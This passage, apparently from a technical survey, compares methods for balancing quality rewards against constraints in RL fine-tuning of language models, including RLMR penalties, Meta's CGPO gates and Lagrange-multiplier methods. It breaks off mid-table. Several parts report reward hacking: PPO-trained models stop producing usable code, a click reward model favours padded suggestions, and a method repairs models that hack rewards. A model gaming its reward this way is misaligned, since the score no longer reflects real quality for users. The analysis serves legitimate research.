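The three reward-based rules so far use a reward's recent slope, relative spread or remaining room. None accounts for how much compliance the designer needs. *What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. In the Qwen App, Alibaba's assistant, it suggests about six further edits to a user's latest image. A reward model trained on users' clicks provides the main quality signal, and other rewards cover format, similarity to the starting model's output, length and diversity.

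The click model favours wordy suggestions. Zhang and colleagues took ten suggestions, padded each with words that did not change the edit, and found that the click model scored the padded version higher all ten times. Optimising clicks alone lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters. They therefore set a target for length, a mean length reward of at least 0.80, and one for diversity, that at most 5% of suggestion lists should score below 0.2 on the diversity reward. After each batch, each of these two weights $\lambda$ changes by

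$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda + 0.1\,\delta,\; 0,\; 1\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which a running average misses the target, and is negative when the target is met. Suppose the running average of the length reward is 0.60. The gap is 0.20, so the weight rises by 0.02 per batch, and from its starting value of 0.5 it reaches the cap in 25 batches. The other weights stay fixed. This is close to the Lagrange multiplier methods that tie a penalty to a stated violation rate.

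In a matched comparison, adding the adaptive weights cut the share of redundant suggestions from 20.8% to 9.6%. It is unclear how much of this came from adjusting the weights during training, because a weight fixed at the cap of 1 might have achieved the same. The weights are capped because Zhang and colleagues found that too much pressure for diversity can lead the model to invent objects that aren't in the image.

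No weighting rule can protect a requirement that has no reward. The share of suggestions that didn't fit the image, such as removing a hat that nobody was wearing, rose from 3.0% before reinforcement learning to 3.7% after it. In a live test, users clicked on a 33.5% higher share of suggestions than with the previous system, up from a 25.3% gain before reinforcement learning. But the gain in how often they kept the edited image fell from 13.7% to 7.5%. When Zhang and colleagues added a reward for fitting the image, these errors fell to 0.9% and the gain in kept images rose to 16.3%, while the gain in clicks hardly changed.

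### How the rules handle a constraint that stops improving

Two cases show how these rules differ. Suppose that in both, quality has levelled off at a mean of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each reward starts with a weight of 0.5. Compliance has levelled off at 10% in the first case and 98% in the second. For the last rule, the designer's target is 95% compliance.

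| Rule | What it reacts to | Weight on compliance, stuck at 10% | Weight on compliance, steady at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AW-GRPO | Slope | stays at 0.50 | stays at 0.50 |
| SAW | Spread relative to the mean | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ | Room left | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Missed target | Gap to the target | rises by 0.085 per batch, up to the cap | falls by 0.003 per batch |

AW-GRPO fails in the first case because its weights stop changing when both slopes are zero, even though 90% of texts still break the constraint. If quality had gained 0.2 before its plateau, the weight on compliance would have risen, but only to 0.55 with $\eta = 1$. The rule also lowers the weight on compliance whenever compliance improves faster than quality, so a climb from 10% to 50% makes further gains harder. It works best at stopping one reward from rising while another falls, as happened in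 the translation task.

The gradient method can make a stuck constraint worse, because it gives more weight to the rewards that the policy can currently learn from most. Suppose the quality gradient has length 1, the compliance gradient has length 0.3, and their inner product is −0.15. Each reward's influence is its squared gradient length plus this inner product, so quality has an influence of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and compliance has 0.09 − 0.15 = −0.06. Quality therefore gains weight and compliance loses it.

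SAW and the saturation-aware rule raise the weight of a constraint when compliance is stuck at a low level, but a higher weight can't create a training signal in a group where no text complies. If each text has a 10% chance of complying, this happens in 43% of groups of eight.

In the second case, the saturation-aware rule cuts the weight on compliance to 0.10 whether the designer would accept 2% violations or none. If the target is out of reach, the missed-target rule has the opposite problem, because the weight climbs to the cap and stays there, which reduces quality. Even so, it is the only one of these rules that lets a designer specify how many violations are acceptable.

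These averages also cover many prompts, so a policy that always keeps to 100-word limits and never keeps to 15-word limits could show 50% compliance and steady progress elsewhere. He et al. note that their batch-level weights miss such differences between prompts, and the other rules miss them too.

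## Penalties and gates that make a violation lose

A hard limit requires that training never make a text that breaks it more likely, and none of these weighting rules guarantees that. In a hypothetical group of four texts scored for quality from 0 to 1, three break the constraint and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, while the only compliant text scores 0.4. Averaging each quality score with the verifier's score, which is 0 for a violation and 1 for compliance, gives 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.70. The mean is 0.425, so the best violator is above average and training makes it more likely.

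| Quality | Verifier | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, penalty of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | fail | +1.18 | +0.13 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | fail | +0.78 | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| 0.3 | fail | −1.18 | −1.41 | −1.13 |
| 0.4 | pass | −0.78 | +1.41 | +1.61 |

Standardising each reward separately does worse here. It gives the two best violators +0.60 and +0.21, because a violation lowers the score only slightly when most of the group shares it. The penalty in the last column of the table lowers the scores of all three violators.

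### A penalty recomputed for each group

That penalty comes from RLMR, Liao and colleagues' method for creative writing. Before GRPO computes the advantages, RLMR subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from the reward of every violating text. The penalty is the same for all violating texts in a group but varies between groups, because it must be large enough to put even the highest-scoring violating text at least a margin $\gamma$ below the group's mean after the penalty.

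Suppose $k$ of the $n$ texts in a group violate the constraint. Let $\bar r$ be the mean reward before the penalty and $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ the highest reward of any violator. The penalty lowers the mean by $k\delta/n$, so the requirement is

$$r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} - \delta \;\le\; \bar r - \frac{k}{n}\,\delta - \gamma.$$

Collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} - \bar r + \gamma}{p}, \qquad p = \frac{n-k}{n},$$

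where $p$ is the share of texts that comply. In the group above, the mean quality is 0.6 and one text in four complies. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.6 + 0.1) / 0.25, or 1.6. The violators drop to −0.7, −0.8 and −1.3, and the new mean is −0.6.

Subtracting $\delta$ from the violators has the same effect on the advantages as adding $\delta$ to the compliant texts. RLMR is therefore a weighted sum that recalculates its weight for each group. With no margin, its bound matches the earlier condition on a fixed weight, which had to exceed 3 in the slogan group. At a margin of 0.5, the value Liao and colleagues generally use, the penalty for that group is 4. The 19-word slogan then gets an advantage of −0.17, and the dull six-word one gets +0.52. If only one text in eight complied and the best violator still led the mean by 1.5, the penalty would rise to 16.

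An enormous penalty would avoid the calculation, but GRPO would then almost ignore quality, as it does with a very large fixed weight. The bound gives the smallest penalty that makes violations lose. However, this penalty discourages the most tempting violation least. In the table, the violating response with a quality of 0.9 gets −0.16, while the one with a quality of 0.3 gets −1.13. A margin of 0.5 would discourage the 0.9 response more strongly, moving it from −0.16 to −0.39.

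The margin is in the same units as the quality score, so a value that suits scores from 0 to 10 is large for scores from 0 to 1. The formula can give a negative penalty when violators already score far below the mean. If a group held one compliant text scoring 9 and one violator scoring 1, the bound at a margin of 0.5 would be −7, and using that as the penalty would raise the violator's score by 7 points. Liao and colleagues require a positive penalty, so an implementation needs a floor on the penalty.

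### Sign and order

The bound controls the sign of a violator's advantage but not the violator's rank. Liao and colleagues illustrate their method with three texts that score 8, 8 and 3, of which only the second violates a constraint. With a margin of 1, the penalty is 4, so the rewards become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5. The weak compliant text still ranks below the violator. Its advantage is −0.93, compared with −0.46 for the violator, so training discourages it twice as strongly.

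The paper also states that compliant samples receive positive advantages, but its own example contradicts this. Advantages in a group sum to zero and every violator's is negative, so at least one compliant text always has a positive advantage, but others may not. Probability therefore moves towards the best compliant texts, and a dull compliant text loses probability only when the group contains a better one. To rank every compliant text above every violator, the penalty would have to exceed the gap between the best violator and the worst compliant text, which is 5 in this example.

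Whether the order matters depends on the value of a violating text. If it is useless, a dull compliant text should rank above it. But in an appendix, Liao and colleagues describe a case where a violating text scored higher than a compliant one. A doctor wanted a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with exact sentences specified for the start and end of the body. The model trained on quality alone wrote a warm letter without the required opening and got 3 points. The model trained with fixed weights included both sentences in a formulaic letter and got 2. The RLMR model also included both, wrote more naturally and got 4. Adding the missing sentence to the warm letter is quicker than fixing the formulaic one, but a 19-word slogan is harder to repair.

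### Groups in which every text violates

If no text complies, $p$ is zero and the bound does not exist. No penalty could help, because subtracting the same amount from every text leaves the advantages unchanged.

An ordinary weighted sum does harm when every text in a group violates the constraint. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that when no text earns the main reward, GRPO's standardising gives a secondary reward its full influence. Even if a designer weights compliance a thousand times as heavily as quality, GRPO still reinforces the violating text with the highest quality score as strongly as if quality were the only reward.

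RLMR discards these groups and samples new prompts in their place, which prevents the harm, but the policy learns nothing from the discarded groups. Discarding them also shifts training towards easier requests. With eight texts per prompt, RLMR discards 66% of the groups for a request that the policy satisfies 5% of the time, but only 6% for one that it satisfies 30% of the time, so the easier request contributes to training almost three times as often.

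### RLMR against its baselines

Liao and colleagues trained on 8,739 writing requests expanded from real examples and balanced by genre. Besides RLMR, they ran GRPO with the quality reward alone, with the verifier's verdict alone, and with a fixed-weight sum (the average of both rewards, each rescaled to 0–1). They also ran RLMR without the filter that discards uninformative groups. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

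| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval win rate | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Verifier only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Fixed weights | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without the filter | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training on quality alone raised WritingBench from 6.14 to 7.05 but lowered IFEval from 83.36% to 80.41% and ComplexBench by more than six points. Average output length grew to over 1,400 tokens. This run got the highest reward model scores, but RLMR did better on both writing benchmarks. Claude models not used in training scored those benchmarks, so some of the extra reward probably came from features that raised only the reward model's scores. RLMR's lead may also come partly from compliance, since WritingBench's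 criteria can include stated lengths and formats.

The verifier-only run, by contrast, had the best ComplexBench score of all but won only about 11 of the 890 WriteEval comparisons, against about 35 for the untrained model. Its IFEval score also fell slightly. The verifier was a language model working through a checklist, whereas IFEval checks instructions with programs, so learning to satisfy the verifier does not ensure a better IFEval score.

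RLMR did better than fixed weights on all four measures, but the filter may explain part of its lead. Liao and colleagues don't say whether their baselines used the filter. If they didn't, the penalty accounts for only 0.21 of the 0.80-point lead on WritingBench, and the filter accounts for the other 0.59. On IFEval, the penalty accounts for the whole lead, because removing the filter raised the score. They also tried only one fixed weighting, an equal average, so a larger fixed weight on compliance might have narrowed the gap.

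The comparison with fixed weights covers three more models.

| Model | Training | WritingBench | WriteEval win rate | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Fixed weights | 6.43 | 10.22% | 74.78% | 85.58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | RLMR | 7.81 | 17.18% | 80.21% | 87.79% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed weights | 7.61 | 26.64% | 77.16% | 83.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | RLMR | 8.13 | 31.69% | 82.01% | 86.43% |
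| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fixed weights | 5.68 | 1.46% | 53.91% | 56.38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RLMR | 7.41 | 3.57% | 52.35% | 60.94% |

RLMR led in 15 of the 16 comparisons across the four models. It scored 1.56 points lower on ComplexBench with the DeepSeek distillation, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. The distilled model also had by far the lowest compliance scores. If it broke constraints more often in training too, the filter would have discarded more of its groups, which might explain the lower score, but the paper does not test this.

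The human evaluation is harder to interpret. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75% in comparisons by experts, but the text reports that RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5% of those with the fixed-weight model, on 200 requests. The paper does not explain the difference. The higher figure may come from counting every comparison that RLMR did not win against the quality-only model as a tie worth half a win, since 45.5 plus half of the remaining 54.5 is exactly 72.75. Because ties were possible, a win rate of 33.5% could still mean that RLMR won more often than it lost against the fixed-weight model, but the experts did not prefer its text in about two-thirds of those comparisons.

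### Rewards that require everything at once

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if a text meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so success on one requirement cannot make up for failure on another.

*Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate for mathematics questions in several languages. The model often reasons better in English, so it tends to switch languages to get the right answer. The reward is 1 only if the reasoning and the answer are both in the language of the question, the output has the required format and the answer is correct. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave a correct answer entirely in the right language, averaged over all the languages in two benchmarks.

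| Training | MMATH | PolyMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| GRPO, rewards for answer and format | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| GRPO with a language reward added | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| All-or-nothing reward with hints | 28.6% | 15.6% |

Without a language reward, GRPO raised the model's score on English MMATH questions from 28.2% to 30.9%, but the trained model scored 0.7% or less in each of the other nine languages. Adding a language reward solved most of that problem on MMATH. The all-or-nothing reward with hints added another 2.3 points, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the hints from that of the reward's form.

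The main drawback of all-or-nothing rewards is that successes can be so rare that most groups of answers contain none. To make successes more likely, Fan and colleagues add a hint to the prompt, the beginning of a worked solution in the question's language. They first tested hints of constant length. With these, the model earned more reward in training than with plain GRPO but did worse on tests, where it had no hints, and its answers became long and repetitive. In their final method, the hint starts as the full solution, shrinks to half of it midway through the schedule and then disappears. Languages with less training data keep their hints for longer. The method switches off hints for a group of languages once enough of that group's questions yield at least one answer with a positive advantage.

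Hints did not solve the problem where success was rarest. In Swahili, the model's PolyMath score was 2.2% before training and 3.4% after it.

### Getting a signal from failures

Successes are also scarce when a writing request has several constraints. If a policy meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, it meets two constraints in 64% of texts, five in 33% and ten in 11%. With ten constraints, 40% of groups of eight texts would contain no success. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar decline in measured results. The untrained model met every constraint in fewer than 10% of texts once a prompt had four constraints. With five, the share was about 12% after ordinary GRPO and about 20% with a variant that stabilises the training signal.

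Increasing the reward for success doesn't help, since GRPO cancels out its size. The usual alternative is to reward the share of constraints that a text meets, as *Instructions are all you need* (2025) does. It scores requirements that a program can check as pass or fail, uses a reward model to estimate the probability that the text meets the others, and averages these values to get the reward. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) and *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describe the choice as between a sparse signal and an ambiguous one. In the slogan group, for example, the 19-word slogan starts with X but is too long, and the 11-word slogan is short enough but starts with O. Each meets one of the two constraints, so both get 0.5, and the reward doesn't indicate which constraint each slogan violates.

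Partial credit can also bring back the trade-offs that an all-or-nothing reward rules out. *ScopeIF* (2026) limits this with a graded reward for near misses. For each violation it measures the degree $v$ and computes $e^{-\alpha v}$, which is close to 1 for a slight violation and close to 0 for a severe one. A text that meets $m$ of $N$ constraints then receives

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\,(m + \bar g),$$

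where $\bar g$ is the average graded score of the constraints it breaks. Because $\bar g$ stays below 1, no collection of near misses can outweigh one more constraint that the text fully meets.

Suppose $v$ is the share by which a slogan exceeds 15 words and $\alpha$ is 3. A 19-word slogan starting with X has a violation of 0.27 and a graded score of 0.45, so its reward is 0.72. A 60-word slogan starting with X gets almost exactly 0.5, and a slogan that meets both constraints gets 1. In a group where every slogan is too long, the shorter ones now have positive advantages, so the policy can learn to shorten its slogans toward the limit.

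This gives up RLMR's guarantee, because the 19-word slogan becomes more likely in such a group even though it breaks the limit. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for progress when a policy almost never complies. Once compliant texts are common, they will usually raise the group's mean reward above that of the near misses. *ScopeIF* does not address writing quality, so a designer would still have to combine its reward with a quality score.

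*Replay Failures as Successes* keeps the all-or-nothing rule but removes the unmet constraints from a failed text's instruction, so that the text becomes a correct answer to an easier request. The overlong slogan, for example, becomes a success for "write a slogan starting with X". This gives the policy more practice with constraints it can already meet, but the rewritten example doesn't train it to meet the word limit.

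### Meta's gate and its judges

RLMR subtracts a penalty from a violator's quality score. A gate goes further and withholds the quality reward altogether. The best-documented example for language models is CGPO (Constrained Generative Policy Optimization), which Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, developed at Meta about a year before RLMR. Its basic reward for text $y$ is

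$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar y$ is a stored baseline answer to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in raw scores into an estimated probability that $y$ is better. The gate needs this conversion because raw scores from a reward model can be negative. Xu and colleagues show a good answer to a safety question that scored −0.44. Without the conversion, that answer would rank below a text that breaks the constraint, which scores exactly zero. The conversion puts every compliant text above zero.

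The gate therefore sets the order of compliant and violating texts, which RLMR does not. The three texts' scores of 8, 8 and 3 would become 8, 0 and 3, and the weak compliant text would rank above the violator. The compliant text's reward would still be below average, giving it an advantage of −0.20 under GRPO. But the gate gives every violator the same reward, so a superb text that is one word too long scores no better than an incoherent violator.

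CGPO uses two kinds of judges. Programs check the final answers to mathematics problems, run unit tests on code and verify more than 30 types of instruction, such as answering in two paragraphs. Language models check for unsafe content, factual claims that contradict a reference answer, and refusals of harmless requests. Each task has its own set of judges, and a response that fails any one of them does not pass the gate. One of the paper's examples shows why the judges are necessary: the reward model scored a calculation with the wrong answer, 15, higher than one with the right answer, −15 (4.75 against 4.59).

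Xu and colleagues tested three ways of using the judges' verdicts:

- CRPG (Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient) subtracts the batch's average gated reward from each text's own and uses the difference as the training signal. It also shrinks the reward of texts that have become much more likely than under the starting model.
- CODPO (Constrained Online Direct Preference Optimization) forms a pair from the compliant text with the highest quality score and the violator with the lowest. It then trains the policy to favour the first over the second.
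- CRRAFT (Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning) removes the violators, along with texts that have drifted too far from the starting model. It imitates the best remaining text, with more weight if its score is high.

These choices treat violations differently. CRPG averages over a batch of prompts, so violators get a negative signal even when every text for their own prompt violates, as long as another prompt in the batch has a compliant text. GRPO gives no signal in that case. CRPG's signal discourages the failed texts but doesn't show the policy a compliant one for that prompt. CRRAFT never directly penalizes a violator. CODPO does, but only the one with the lowest quality. In the group at the start of this section, it would pair the compliant text with the violator that scored 0.3 and would not penalize the one that scored 0.9.

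The experiments started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and a short round of training on preference pairs. The main baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with one reward model for all tasks and no judges. Each online run lasted 600 steps.

| Benchmark | Start | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 (chat), win rate | 13.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
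| Arena-Hard (difficult requests), win rate | 18.8% | 24.3% | 31.2% | 36.8% | 16.8% |
| IFEval, average of four accuracy scores | 75% | 81% | 83% | 83% | 70% |
| MBPP (programming), no examples in prompt | 51% | 0.2% | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| MBPP, four examples in prompt | 57% | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| HumanEval (programming), no examples in prompt | 15% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four examples in prompt | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
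| Unsafe answers | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 16% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

PPO's collapse in programming is the clearest sign of reward hacking. Its scores fell almost to zero when the prompt contained no examples, but with four examples it still solved over 60% of the problems. The model could apparently still program but had stopped presenting code in a usable form.

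PPO and CGPO also differed in their reward models and task-specific settings, so these columns alone can't isolate the effect of the judges. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the CRPG run without judges and kept everything else the same. Zero-shot programming scores declined after about 180 steps, much as they had under PPO, and mathematics scores improved less than with judges. This is good evidence that the gate prevented the collapse.

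The evidence for stated limits on writing is weaker. On IFEval, the two better optimisers beat PPO by only 2 points, and CODPO finished 5 points below the starting model. CODPO may have done worse because it uses the worst violator as the negative example, but other differences between the optimisers could also explain the result. The gate also did not remove every trade-off. CRPG had the fewest needless refusals but the most unsafe answers.

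### Gates on a graded score

CGPO's gate depends on a pass-or-fail result. Li and colleagues tested gates based on a continuous quality score while training a chat model to give shorter answers. These gates applied a length penalty only when an answer's quality score exceeded a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the answers became too short and the task reward was lower than with ordinary GRPO. Multiplying the quality score by a length factor instead matched GRPO's reward and shortened answers moderately.

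One possible reason is that the penalty can make better writing earn less around the quality threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the penalty for a long answer is 0.10. A long answer with a quality of 0.69 keeps its full reward, but one with a quality of 0.71 drops to 0.61. GDPO's conditioned reward avoids this because it adds a reward when the answer is right instead of subtracting a penalty. For a hard word limit, a gate that rewards quality only when the text meets the limit has the same advantage, as long as the verifier is accurate.

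### When decoding can enforce the limit

Some constraints can be enforced without a reward. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of any next token that would break a rule to zero at each step, and the model samples from the rest. This works when the program can detect a violation in an unfinished text, as it can with a banned word, an opening letter or the syntax of a data format. For the slogan, the program would allow only tokens beginning with X at the first step, so every slogan would begin with X without any training.

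A word limit is a harder case. The program can force the text to end after the fifteenth word, but a slogan that would have run to nineteen words then stops in the middle of a phrase. The policy still has to learn to finish the slogan within the limit, and a quality reward can teach this if the training samples are generated under the same constraint. A truncated slogan is then compared only with other slogans that obey the limit, so its poor quality score counts against it.

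Token-by-token rules cannot enforce a humorous tone or faithfulness to a source, because a violation may become clear only once the text is complete. For these constraints, and whenever the developer cannot control decoding, the model has to learn to comply during training.

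## Holding violations to a target rate with Lagrange multipliers

Penalties and gates suit limits that no text may break, but a designer can often accept a few violations. An advertiser who automatically filters out overlong slogans loses little if 5% of them fail, but loses a lot if eliminating the last few failures makes every slogan dull. In such cases, the designer can set a tolerated violation rate and let training find the weight that achieves it. A rate is also easier to choose than a weight, because 5% always means one text in 20, whereas the effect of a weight of 3 depends on the scale of the quality reward and on how well the policy already complies.

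### The constrained problem

Let $J_q(\pi)$ be the average quality of the texts that policy $\pi$ writes, $V(\pi)$ its violation rate and $d$ the tolerated rate. The task is then

$$\max_\pi\; J_q(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\pi) \le d.$$

The standard method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$, called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_q(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V(\pi) - d\big).$$

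Training adjusts the policy to maximize $\mathcal{L}$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the tolerated rate, the bracket is positive, so increasing $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without limit. If a policy stays within the rate, $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the average quality. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest average quality among those that meet the target.

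Training alternates between two updates. The policy takes an ordinary reinforcement learning step with the reward $q - \lambda c$, where $q$ is a text's quality and $c$ is 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. (The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every text, so it drops out.) The multiplier then moves in proportion to the gap between the observed violation rate $\hat V$ and the target:

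$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat V - d)\big).$$

Suppose the tolerated rate is 5%, the current batch has 20% violations, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1.0. The gap is 0.15, so the multiplier rises by 0.075 to 1.075. If violations later fall to 2%, the multiplier drops by 0.015 per step.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare this update to a thermostat and use it to repair models that have already learned to hack a reward. They reconstruct a reward that explains the model's behaviour, separate out the part they attribute to hacking, and cap that part's average, typically at 10–20% of its original value.

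A multiplier can reach targets that no fixed weight can select. Suppose a policy can write only two of the earlier slogans, the compliant one with a quality of 7.0 and the 19-word one with a quality of 9.0. Always writing the long slogan maximizes average reward at any weight below 2, and always writing the compliant one does at any weight above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture of the two gets the same average reward. A designer who tolerates 5% violations wants the long slogan 5% of the time, for an average quality of 7.1, but no fixed weight favors that mixture over all others. A multiplier can approximate it by moving up and down around 2.

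Real policies switch less abruptly, because they can write many different texts and the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages a complete switch. A fixed weight can then produce an intermediate violation rate, but the designer has to find that weight by trial and error.

### Capping rewards that stop being useful

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers on text before the work on GRPO. They studied the problem of training a model on several rewards past the point where those rewards are useful. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model wrote the next turn of a conversation, and two rewards compared its reply with the one in the transcript. METEOR measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward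 is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

They judged the replies by a separate evaluation score, which averages three metrics of overlap with the original reply and three metrics of diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the evaluation score first rose and then fell. They use the term "proxy point" for the reward value at which the score starts to fall.

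The two rewards are correlated, so the best value for one depends on the other. To find a joint proxy point, Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the reward and evaluation scores from these runs and took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. The constrained methods aimed for 0.23 on METEOR and 0.48 on intent. Targets that allowed for the correlation worked better than targets estimated separately.

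They compared five training objectives, all based on PPO:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| PPO | maximise a fixed-weight sum of the two rewards |
| PPO-SAT | minimise a fixed-weight sum of squared distances from the two targets |
| All-PPO | maximise the sum, but keep each reward at or below its target |
| μ-PPO | stay close to the starting model, with each reward at or above its target |
| ξ-PPO | stay close to the starting model, with each reward exactly at its target |

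The last three methods use multipliers. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down once it passes its target. PPO and All-PPO also limit the KL divergence from the starting model. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the usual way of doing this already resembles a multiplier, because its coefficient rises when the divergence exceeds a set value and falls when the divergence is below it.

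Over five runs each, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. PPO's weights were the best found in ten trial runs, and finding the proxy points also took ten runs, so both sides had a similar budget. Setting the targets 10% lower made the evaluation score level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO held its evaluation score better than PPO, whose weights suited the original length.

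A variant called NM-PPO searches for proxy points within a single run. A hill-climbing algorithm proposes new targets, ξ-PPO trains until it reaches them, and the algorithm uses the evaluation score to choose where to search next. With BLEU added as a third reward, NM-PPO beat PPO with a third as many total training steps, counting PPO's trial runs. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that few combinations of targets were achievable in this task, so the search may have started near a good one.

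These experiments show that multipliers can hold average scores near stated targets, but they provide little evidence about whether the replies improved. Moskovitz and colleagues chose the evaluation score because it falls when either reward rises too far, not to model human preferences. One of their sample conversations ends with a speaker disappointed about not getting into New York University. The original reply offers sympathy. The ξ-PPO model replied "What did you do?" and scored 0.65, while the PPO model asked what the speaker was trying to hide and scored 0.62.

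The later paper *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline, replacing the simpler metrics with a single reward from a language model.

### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the same idea to helpful answers that may be harmful. Their annotators ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and labels trained a cost model, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. PPO then maximised the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. The multiplier follows

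$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive without clipping.

Dai and colleagues compared the Lagrange multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but improved on the starting model by less than the multiplier did. The comparison is better than most in this area because it covers a wide range of fixed weights, but it tested none between 2 and 5, where a good weight might lie.

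Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also used new annotations and newly trained reward and cost models, and from the second round the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

A limit on average cost also doesn't control how often answers are harmful. In the last two rounds, the average cost had to be at most −3. Three safe answers with a cost of −6 and one harmful answer with a cost of +6 meet that limit exactly, although a quarter of the answers are harmful. Similarly, if a word limit applied only to average length, a few very short slogans could offset many long ones.

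### Multipliers in GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) avoids this by making every cost pass/fail. The cost $C_k$ is 1 if a text breaks constraint $k$ and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the violation rate, so the designer sets the threshold to the rate they will tolerate. The paper's method, Constrained GRPO, combines these costs with GRPO.

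It also changes the form of the multipliers. Each constraint has an adjustable number $z_k$, the main reward has its own number $z_R$, and a softmax turns these into weights that sum to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_R = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

With two constraints and all three numbers at zero, every weight is 0.33. If the policy breaks the first constraint too often and its number rises to 2, its weight grows to 0.79 and the other two weights shrink to 0.11 each. A frequently violated constraint can thus dominate training without making the total penalty very large.

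### How one multiplier disturbs the others

GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so the multipliers can come in before or after that step. The obvious choice is to form the combined score $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$ and standardise it. Girgis and colleagues show what this does by rewriting the resulting advantage in terms of the separately standardised scores $Z$:

$$A = \tilde\lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \tilde\lambda_k Z_{C_k}, \qquad \tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}.$$

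Here $\sigma_{C_k}$ is the standard deviation of cost $k$ in the group, and $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the combined score. The reward's weight is rescaled in the same way. The weights $\tilde\lambda$ apply to the standardised scores, and they differ from the multipliers in two ways.

The numerator $\sigma_{C_k}$ brings back the problem of unequal spreads. In the slogan group, quality's spread is 3.2 times that of the verifier's score, so when both multipliers are 0.5, the constraint has less than a third of quality's effective weight. The constraint's multiplier would have to reach 0.76 for the two to have equal influence.

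The denominator $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, so changing one changes every effective weight. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, half the texts in a group break a word limit, one in ten lacks a required phrase, and quality and the two violations are uncorrelated. To isolate the effect of the denominator, let the multipliers sum to any value, not just 1.

| Multiplier on the word limit | Effective weight, quality | Effective weight, word limit | Effective weight, phrase |
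|---|---|---|---|
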